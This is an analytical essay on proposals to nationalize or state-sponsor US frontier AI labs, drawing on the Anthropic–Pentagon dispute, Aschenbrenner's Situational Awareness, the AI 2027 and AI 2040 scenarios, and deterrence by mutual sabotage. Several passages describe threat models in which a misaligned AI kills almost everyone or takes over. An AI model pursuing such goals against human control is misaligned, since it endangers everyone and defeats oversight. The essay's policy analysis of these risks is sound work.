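In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the dispute brought the question of nationalization to a wider public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms, according to Claw Times, relaying an article in The Atlantic.

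Hegseth instead labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to keep its products out of military contracts. It was the first American AI company to receive the label, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026). Treating Anthropic's technology as too dangerous for the military to rely on conflicted with the other threat, which treated it as too valuable to do without. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

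No court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that a model without its restrictions was a product it did not supply, which is a ground for refusing a rated order. The Pentagon could have answered that it was the same model under different conditions of use. If the Pentagon had won, officials would have gained real control over how AI companies sell their models without owning any shares in them. An order to train a new model would be harder to defend, because the company would have to create something it had never offered to anyone.

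Hegseth's label punished Anthropic but did not transfer any decisions to the state. Anthropic continued to choose its own training runs and kept its restrictions. Like any customer, the government is entitled to stop buying, but a label that also affects other contractors goes beyond that.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of advanced models. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord lets more people see what happens inside the companies, but it doesn't change who decides on training and release.

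On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. It is apparently a renamed version of the "AI Force" he had announced ten days earlier, when he said that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that security will be a priority, and the body could be used to plan stronger measures. But it would need authority from a statute or a contract to have power over private companies.

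Federal officials could do more to coordinate the companies without commanding them. In September, subscribers to four AI services brought a proposed class action claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow development. A voluntary agreement under Title VII of the Defense Production Act can give participants a defense against such claims if they follow the act's procedures. Officials could in principle use such an agreement to help rival developers share safety research or pool computing power, with each company free to leave. This would be a form of state sponsorship even if the agreement were meant to slow development.

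### The 2026 case for a takeover

Spencer Ackerman wanted the government to go much further. In his 30 October column, he cited a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also argued that the executives who control AI are untrustworthy, and that people outside the companies cannot tell whether the warnings are honest or a way to attract investors. In a follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) called the matter one of sovereignty. He wanted the owners to receive nothing and suggested using the Defense Production Act.

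His strongest point is about who should accept the risk. If a private laboratory's own researchers think their work might kill everyone, it is reasonable to ask why shareholders should decide whether it continues. But this supports public control over dangerous training, which Congress could establish by licensing or banning it. A government that took over the laboratories could still race to build AGI, and Kuiken's case for government possession of AGI rested on winning such a race. If the warnings are a way to inflate share prices, the remedy is to prosecute fraud, and taking over the companies would leave the public holding overvalued assets.

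Ackerman's legal argument fails. The Defense Production Act has not authorized the government to requisition property in more than seventy years, and no statute can remove the constitutional duty to pay for what the government takes. Ackerman wrote the follow-up because many readers had mistaken the original column for a bailout proposal. One of them pointed out that France paid its industrialists huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. A lawful American takeover would probably also require paying the owners huge sums.

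Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute replied in June to proposals ranging from full government ownership to small stakes. He argued that companies in a market find out which ideas work by trying different ones, while a government owner would have to choose which firms, technical methods and uses to support. He preferred broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer argues persuasively against a single state laboratory. If officials had devoted all the country's chips to the largest possible training run in 2025, they might have left too few for work on better algorithms, which Kaplan credits with much of the recent progress. Thierer's argument is weaker against people who fear the technology itself, since companies in a market also discover dangerous things, and discover them sooner if more companies are looking. He also overreaches in treating a small passive government stake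 as central control. The better objection is that the government would profit from a company it has to regulate, and might go easy on it.

Opposition to government stakes in companies crosses party lines. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the libertarian Republican Rand Paul and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, have both criticized Trump's interventions in companies. Mike Masnick at Techdirt accused Republicans of hypocrisy for accepting such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. Political opposition may make the stakes harder to expand, though the charge of hypocrisy doesn't show that they are a bad idea.

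In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard observes that AI developers now resemble heavy industry, with land, buildings, gas turbines and enormous computing power. In a takeover, the government could seize all of these, along with the model weights, which would be valuable at first but would quickly become outdated. The researchers, however, could resign immediately. General Groves could appeal to the war effort to persuade scientists to join the Manhattan Project and stay. A peacetime government that had just confiscated researchers' shares would find this much harder.

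### How sponsorship could turn into control

The Commission's program would have let officials control the industry without taking anyone's property. If chips are scarce enough, a company without a DX rating cannot compete. In early 2026, Hegseth could threaten Anthropic's government business. If DX ratings had been widely used in the industry, he could also have threatened its priority access to chips, which matters far more to a developer that earns most of its money outside government.

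Contracts could have a similar effect more slowly. In a first five-year agreement, the government might ask only for access to models and ordinary security. By the time of renewal, the company would have built data centers expecting federal money, and officials could ask for clearances for its staff, approval before each release or exclusive use of the strongest model. Each condition might be reasonable by itself, but together they would let the state decide who could use the company's AGI, even though shareholders would still own the company.

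The largest companies can still afford to refuse federal money, but a financial crash would change that. A crash is probably the most likely route to public ownership, because shareholders facing bankruptcy welcome a buyer. During the 2008–2009 crisis, the government took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG and about 61% of General Motors in exchange for rescuing them.

When the government rescued General Motors, officials pushed out its chief executive but mostly left its managers to design and sell cars, and the Treasury sold its last shares in 2013. The government wanted the company to survive and didn't need its cars, but if it rescued an AI developer during a race with China, it would want to use the developer's AI.

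## How the official proposals relate to AGI scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a route from government contracts to state control of AGI five months before the Commission made its recommendation. The scenario *AI 2027* described a similar route in 2025, but the team that wrote it argued in 2026 that the United States should do something quite different. Only Aschenbrenner's work appeared early enough that it could have influenced the Commission.

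### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, when officials would start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected the work to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He forecast an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

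He expected the government to start the project out of fear, as it had responded to Covid in March 2020, when American politicians who had been dismissing the virus shut down the country within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Leading scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. Then something would frighten them, perhaps a model that could help novices make bioweapons or could hack critical systems by itself. He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies would be a major part of the trigger.

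Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be "literal nationalization", though it might be. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in the form of a joint venture of the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, which would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. But he also expected the government to be "at the helm", and a merged project directed by the state is nationalized as far as control is concerned, regardless of who owns the shares.

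Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Two trillion dollars over four years would be $500 billion a year, which as a share of the economy is nearly four times the Manhattan Project's peak.

His main reason was that a private company probably cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing its models a top priority, so a lead in AGI would be worth little without the government's help. He also thought that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He feared that competing companies would rush, whereas a single project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to delay a risky training run. Finally, he believed only a government could form an alliance of democracies, or offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stayed out of the race.

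Aschenbrenner called his main claim "descriptive", although he also called the project the only sane option. A reader can accept his forecast that the government will take charge of AGI without accepting his advice that it should. Frightened officials may well take charge, but they wouldn't necessarily handle AGI well, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he was not confident they would.

### *AI 2027*

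*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which leads its American rivals by three to nine months. The government never sets up a national project at a stroke. It tightens its hold through contracts, at first mainly out of fear of China and later also out of fear of the AI and of OpenBrain itself:

| Scenario date | What the government does |
|---|---|
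| Late 2026 | The Defense Department expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research |
| February 2027 | The president receives a memo with options up to full nationalization, but only adds security requirements to the contract. After Chinese spies steal a model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
| May 2027 | The contract requires security clearances within two months for everyone working on the models |
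| August 2027 | Officials wiretap employees, and plan how to use the Defense Production Act to give rivals' data centers to OpenBrain |
| October 2027 | Government employees join company leaders on an "Oversight Committee" |
| November 2027, in one ending only | The president uses the act to shut down the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain |

The president rejects nationalization in February because technology industry advisers say it would ruin a productive industry. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. These details are sensible because a company's staff can leave and officials cannot easily replace them.

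*AI 2027* splits into two endings when the committee has to decide whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 against continuing. The leaders of rival companies then accept "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the merged project, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Five to ten executives and a similar number of officials, including the president, run the merged project.

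Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The forced merger is part of the slowdown ending, so it is weak evidence of what they expected. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they did not predict full nationalization and expected the government to treat AI companies more like uranium miners.

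The legal details also depend on the ending. The August plan to take data centers has no clear legal basis, because the government's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expired in 1953. The November version works because the companies agree not to sue and accept token payments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes another possible route, which is the president's power under the same act to control the distribution of scarce materials and services. Read literally, this power could leave nobody outside a government project with enough computing power for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

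### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo is executive director, published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, its lead author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that he wanted the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. *AI 2040* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does try to predict what would happen if they did.

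In the story, the American president proposes a deal to China in 2029, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first steps. All new training runs stop, but companies may keep running existing models. Large data center owners and chipmakers declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research resumes publicly in 2030 and pauses in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts. The careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

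Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, rather than governments, would train the models and sell their use. They would work in monitored data centers, below a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. This binding ceiling would give states a great deal of power, but companies would still choose their own projects below it, so the plan is closer to strict licensing than to nationalization.

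The paper compares this with several alternatives. The closest to a Manhattan Project is Plan B, in which the major American developers merge into one project under the president, sabotage China's program to widen their lead, and use that lead for safety research. Other countries ask how they can check what the project is doing, but they get no satisfactory answer because the United States will not admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks grow into physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating toward war.

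Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the same group, explains why such a race is hard to leave. The United States could impose its will on everyone else with AI it still controlled, or do so sooner by trusting AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either outcome coming and escalate first. The two countries could also make a deal later, but they would then have many more chips to account for and even less trust. Marsh also worries about power at home, because leaders of a secret project can always claim that strategy requires them to keep the models to themselves.

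Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimates each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming that governments began it in early 2029. He gives Plan A a 72% chance, Plan B 50%, and Plan D, a private race at nearly full speed, 25%. He has little confidence in the exact figures, and nobody could check them, but he ranks a national project above an unrestrained private race. The advantage comes from using the lead to slow down, which the Commission did not ask for. The authors warn that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which they think would be worse than the status quo.

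They do not expect the outcome they prefer. Five of them put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%, Plan B at 8–15%, and Plan D at 25–50%.

### The official texts beside the scenarios

| | Aim | Who is in control | Secrecy | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 recommendation | Race to AGI and acquire it | Not stated; companies work under contract | No rules | No provision |
| Genesis Mission | Apply AI to science | Energy Department for its platform, companies for their own models | Vetted users, with some open models planned | No provision |
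| *Situational Awareness* | Reach superintelligence before China and survive it | Government, through a joint venture | Secure site, vetting and constant monitoring | Government decides when to delay training |
| *AI 2027* | Keep the American lead | OpenBrain, then a joint committee | Few officials know, until a leak | Committee splits 6–4 over a suspect model |
| *AI 2040* | Delay superintelligence until people can trust it | Companies, below limits that governments set | Research is public, customers' use is private | Guarded data centers, AI systems watching one another, a pause in 2035 |

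The 2024 recommendation is closest to Aschenbrenner's scenario in its aim. He and the commissioners wanted the United States to reach AGI before China, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and expected existing companies to do the work under contract.

Aschenbrenner's proposal and the Commission's differ on nearly everything else. Aschenbrenner thought security alone made a government project necessary, but the Commission did not propose any security rules. He wanted a clear chain of command, with Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials, while the Commission did not name a lead agency. The Commission adopted his goal but left out most of his reasons for wanting the government to run the project.

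The Genesis Mission matches none of the scenarios. It aims to improve science, and Trump did not merge any companies, put officials on their boards or limit what they may train. The Energy Department's interest in open models resembles Plan A only slightly. The department would publish some of its own scientific models, whereas Plan A would make almost all AI research at every company visible so that countries could check on one another.

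Aschenbrenner begins his chapter by listing well-meaning ideas that he considers a category error, including a public cloud with "a few hundred million in compute for academics". The department's first awards under Genesis were about that size. Genesis has grown since, but it still looks more like that public cloud than the project he predicted.

### Whether Aschenbrenner influenced the Commission

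The dates allow it:

- On 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, according to Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*.
- On 23 June, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave readers ten takeaways from the 165-page paper.
- On 2 August, Kannegieter criticized its assumptions in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.
- In September, Ivanka Trump recommended it on the social network X as an important read.
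- On 11 October, the Commission stopped updating its report, which it published on 19 November.
- In February 2025, Michael Kuiken said that he had put the idea to his fellow commissioners, but he did not name a source.

Anyone in Washington with an interest in AI could easily have come across the essays before the Commission finished its report, but this does not show that any commissioner read them or was influenced by them. Ivanka Trump's post is weaker evidence than it may seem, because she held no office and the commissioners answered to the congressional leaders who had appointed them. Her endorsement does show that the essays had reached the Trump family, which might matter for what the president did later.

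Better evidence would be a citation in the Commission's report, a witness who presented the essays at a hearing, an early draft that borrowed from them, or a commissioner who said he had read them. Axios' interview with Kuiken contains none of these. Kuiken's argument also differs from Aschenbrenner's. He worried that China might be further ahead than American intelligence agencies knew, while Aschenbrenner worried mainly that China would steal what American companies had made.

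The similarities between the texts do not show whether the commissioners drew on Aschenbrenner, because most of the shared ideas were already common. Politicians had compared energy research to the Manhattan Project in 2009, Levin and Maas had applied the comparison to AGI in 2020, and Trump's allies were using it for military AI in July 2024. The US government contracts with companies for almost everything it doesn't make itself. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the commissioners had adopted one of Aschenbrenner's unusual ideas, such as merging the companies or moving their researchers to a secure site.

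Others also promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the idea's influence on the Biden administration to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and the research organizations CSET and RAND. CSET testified to the Commission in 2024, though not about a crash program, whereas no contact between Aschenbrenner and the commissioners is on record.

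The best sign of Aschenbrenner's influence is that the Commission chose AGI as the goal. Commissioners who study trade and security would have had little reason to choose it unless someone had persuaded them that AGI was close. In the summer of 2024, Aschenbrenner was making that case more prominently than almost anyone, though the heads of the AI companies were making it too. His essays quite plausibly helped produce the recommendation, but nobody has shown that they did.

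*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could not have influenced the 2024 text, because both came out later. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. This is better evidence of an official reading a scenario than anything available for the Commission, but the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched six months later, has almost nothing in common with *AI 2027*.

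By 2026 the scenario writers could speak to lawmakers directly. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. If Congress takes up a verified slowdown or a national project in 2027, historians will be able to consult the hearing transcript.

### How later writers used the recommendation

The Commission's influence on later writers is easier to establish, because they cite it. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the recommendation to show that the government may want more control over AI as it learns what AI means for national security. The paper then considers how to make a centralized project safer, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that experts disagree about the likelihood, but that a plausible scenario deserves analysis. This is a fair use of the recommendation, since the argument requires only that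 serious people have proposed such a project.

The executive summary of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. It then presents the Commission's proposal as the most far-reaching of the "growing calls" for the government to help secure AI research. This makes the proposal look like a response to Aschenbrenner's argument about theft. The Commission did call for deeper government involvement, but it did not call for better security at AI companies.

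In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt had joined Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI. Schmidt promoted competition with China but thought a government crash program was a bad way to compete.

These citations risk double counting. If Aschenbrenner's forecast inspired Kuiken, a later writer who cites both the forecast and the recommendation would seem to have two independent reasons to expect a national project, even though the second came partly from the first. Even if Kuiken had the idea independently, the recommendation is evidence that twelve advisers were willing to approve it. It is much weaker evidence of what a president or Congress will do, and Congress's two years of inaction are better evidence of that.

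### What tabletop exercises and stories can show

In a tabletop exercise, people play presidents, company heads and others, and decide what to do as organizers describe the consequences. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 of these while preparing *AI 2027*, and also got comments from more than 100 people. They found that playing through events forced them to be much more concrete than in ordinary discussion. Their introduction doesn't include the rules or results, so readers can't learn from it how often players chose to start a national project, or why.

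An exercise could test this. Organizers might give twenty groups the same briefing, except that ten would hear that China is three months behind and ten that it is two years behind. In each group, the player acting as president would then have to choose whether to leave the companies alone, give one of them priority for chips, or merge them. If the players who heard that China was three months behind merged the companies far more often, the organizers would have learned that a narrow lead makes such players more likely to choose a takeover.

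A game about AGI would still not show what a real president would do. Players face no lawsuits, elections or falling share prices, and they are told at the outset that AGI is coming, which many real officials doubt.

The AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for writing a detailed, plausible account of a policy succeeding to find its gaps. This exercise would quickly expose gaps in the Commission's 2024 recommendation. Once Congress passed the bill, someone would have to decide whether to fund one company or five. If the favored company had a model a year later that might be misaligned, with China three months behind, nobody would have the authority to stop. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented a committee to handle that situation in their scenario, but the Commission's text doesn't provide for one.

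The details that make a story useful also make it less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Readers tend to find a detailed account more likely than a vague one because it is easier to picture. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that *AI 2040* has the United States make only good decisions, while other countries have to behave believably. The story can therefore show that the plan is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that American politicians would carry it out.

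### The scenarios' dates and December 2026

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected the project to start has only just begun. By December 2026 the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions for an AGI project, and no researchers had moved to a secure government site. He was partly right about the political mood. Senators had proposed studying nationalization, the defense secretary had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company, and the president had put an intelligence chief in charge of a task force on superintelligence. But Trump was also promising not to hinder the industry, which showed less alarm than Aschenbrenner had described.

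Aschenbrenner had warned that the government would be late. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the resulting committee on uranium did so little that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Given that delay, two years of inaction after the Commission's report are not enough to refute the forecast. The AI committee that Congress created in 2025 to study AGI rather than build it could even be a similar slow start.

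*AI 2027* has been less accurate about how events would unfold than about which issues would arise. It has the Defense Department moving closer to the leading developer in late 2026, but the Pentagon spent part of that year trying to push Anthropic, one of the leaders, out of military contracts. The actual threat to use the Defense Production Act came about a year and a half before the scenario's contingency plan. Officials in the scenario want rival companies' chips so that OpenBrain can stay ahead of China, whereas Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its models.

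Real senators and newspaper columnists had also been discussing nationalization in public for months by February 2027, when a staffer in the story raises it in a private memo.

In the scenario, China also starts to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, and its best researchers gradually join a single company. This is hard to reconcile with what Chan told a House committee that April, that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The discrepancy is serious because fear of a centralized Chinese program drives much of the American government's behavior in the rest of the story.

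Most of the takeover dates in *AI 2027* are still to come, and its authors never treated them as certain. They have said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *AI 2040* they moved the full automation of AI research without a deal to 2030, and the government's decisive choice to 2029. If the White House has no nationalization memo by February 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the scenario, and the order of events is a better test. In *AI 2027*, officials first tighten security after China steals a model, then take seats on a committee after a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's AI may be misaligned and the public turns against the company. The real disputes of 2026, by contrast, were mostly about what the military could do with the models and who would share in the profits.

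## Arguments for and against a state race to AGI

The commissioners never set out a full argument for racing to AGI. Their recommendation, Kuiken's and Helberg's interviews, and Aschenbrenner's warnings about theft together suggest one with four premises:

1. AGI will give a decisive advantage to the country that has it first.
2. China may get there first.
3. American companies alone will be too slow, or too easily robbed, to prevent this.
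4. An American lead is safer than a Chinese one.

The conclusion that the US government should fund a race to AGI and win it depends on all four premises. For example, if being first is not decisive, the country that comes second can catch up, and a crash program achieves little.

### Would being first be decisive?

Kuiken and Helberg said that being first would matter, but they did not explain how AGI would give one nuclear power control over another. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe a mechanism, although they oppose a race. They expect an "intelligence recursion", much like Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own. A country that started this a few months before its rivals could get far ahead. It could then use superhuman AI scientists to develop new missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, and field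 them faster than anyone could respond.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country could gain a decisive military advantage only if its military power grew very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or step in to stop it. The country would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence by leaving its rival unable to retaliate. They focus on superintelligence because they think the case for AGI is less clear. With AGI, the advantage might go to whichever country spread it through its economy, even if another had built it first. The premise that winning the race brings a decisive advantage is therefore weaker for the lower of the Commission's two standards, AI that matches people but does not surpass them.

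Nuclear deterrence would be a serious obstacle even for superintelligence. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country can keep its launch systems off outside networks, and that more speculative attacks, such as tiny drones jamming missile launchers, would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures that superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Those who believe superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage can reply that nobody knows what a far better mind would invent. That is true, but it also means nobody can test their belief before the race is over.

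Delaney also notes that no single milestone decides the race, because a country's advantage depends on how far ahead it is. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, it would gain almost nothing.

### What China is doing

The 2024 report offered almost no evidence that China was racing to AGI. The much larger body of evidence available two years later shows that the Chinese government supports AI companies generously but has no publicly known program to build AGI. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. They found that leading developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. China's State Council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international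 influence". The committees think the aims of this state sponsorship are market share and foreign dependence on Chinese technology.

Chinese officials mainly want AI that people use throughout the economy and that the state can monitor and steer, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to this policy and partly to the constraints on their industry. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

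Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that Tang Jie announced the plan to employees in an internal letter. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. These plans matter to the race argument because China could get AGI first without a state program, if a company built it and the government then took control of it.

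Chinese officials have started to discuss the dangers too. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The governments had already agreed in September to set up a formal AI dialogue, as *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes. A government could easily make such statements while racing in secret, but they are at least as easy to explain if China isn't racing.

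How far Chinese models trail US models depends on the measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap shrank to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, puts it at around 3%. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

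A small difference in scores can reflect a long delay. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, their scores differ by only 3 percentage points, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

The House committees argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a Zhipu model that, in September, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That comparison still puts Zhipu about five months behind, so the gap had hardly changed. The committees' argument about safety is stronger. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, so a five-month lead gives defenders little protection.

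*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Having so many developers makes China's industry hard to defeat by beating or blocking any one company. It also makes the industry look unlike a Manhattan Project, which would concentrate chips and researchers in one place.

Part of China's AI progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability from what Chinese developers get through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other American help, and ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The same distinction complicates the case for speeding up, because a faster American program would also speed up the Chinese developers who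 learn from its models, unless it stopped the copying.

Public evidence suggests that American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones and that the Chinese government has other priorities. China could still reach AGI first, particularly if one of its companies found a much better method.

### Are the companies too slow or too easily robbed?

There is little reason to think the companies are too slow. They already spend several times what a Manhattan-scale program would cost, and more money alone would not produce better algorithms.

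The argument about theft is stronger. Even a long lead is worth very little if a rival can copy the leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without the government's help, companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax".

However, the government could help guard the models without funding a race, and a government project would not necessarily be secure. Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies obtained key information from the original Manhattan Project. They add that extreme security could drive away talented researchers, and that putting the work in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Guards and clearances also do little to prevent distillation. The House committees report that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts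 to harvest the outputs of American models, which they could keep doing as long as the companies sold access to the public.

### Would an American lead be safer?

Katzke and Futerman accept that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. If AI could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower Congress and the courts. A project run quickly and in secret would leave little time to build checks on them. Supporters of a race can answer that a Chinese lead would carry the same danger, with fewer checks to begin with. That is a good answer only if the two countries could not both hold back.

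The case for a race also depends on the winner being able to control its AI. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether the United States or China built it. Aschenbrenner hoped that a project with a clear lead could use some of it for safety work. Katzke and Futerman reply that a clear lead would give China a reason to attack, while a narrow one would leave no time for that work. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to weaken safety practices and regulation.

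### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, criticize the Commission's proposal directly. They call the plan to get superintelligence first and keep it a "monopoly strategy", and think rivals would not stand by and let it succeed. Their argument, with details that Hendrycks and Khoja added later, runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. If it lost control, the AI could destroy them. Either way, its rivals' survival is at stake.
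2. Rivals cannot rely on a promise of restraint, because afterward nobody could enforce it.
3. They can see the project coming, since it needs enormous data centers and the companies keep secrets badly.
4. They can damage it with cyberattacks, by blocking the supply of chips or, as a last resort, with missiles.
5. They will therefore threaten sabotage, and carry it out if threats fail.
6. A state that expects this will not make an open bid for dominance.

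Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want the great powers to stabilize it by discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, responding in small steps and allowing inspections. The Commission gave a rival reason for alarm when it publicly proposed a race.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the threat would work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. It finds that the biggest problem is the red line, the point at which a rival would act. Automated AI research develops gradually out of ordinary AI-assisted programming, so a government watching from abroad might not notice when a company crossed the line. Inspections would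 help, but a government might need a credible threat to get them, and the threat might not be credible without them.

Sabotage might also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

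Jason Ross Arnold shares the worry about visibility in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, unlike progress in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can deter without a precise red line, as American threats apparently have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. This reply is reasonable, but those projections are guesses about something that has never happened.

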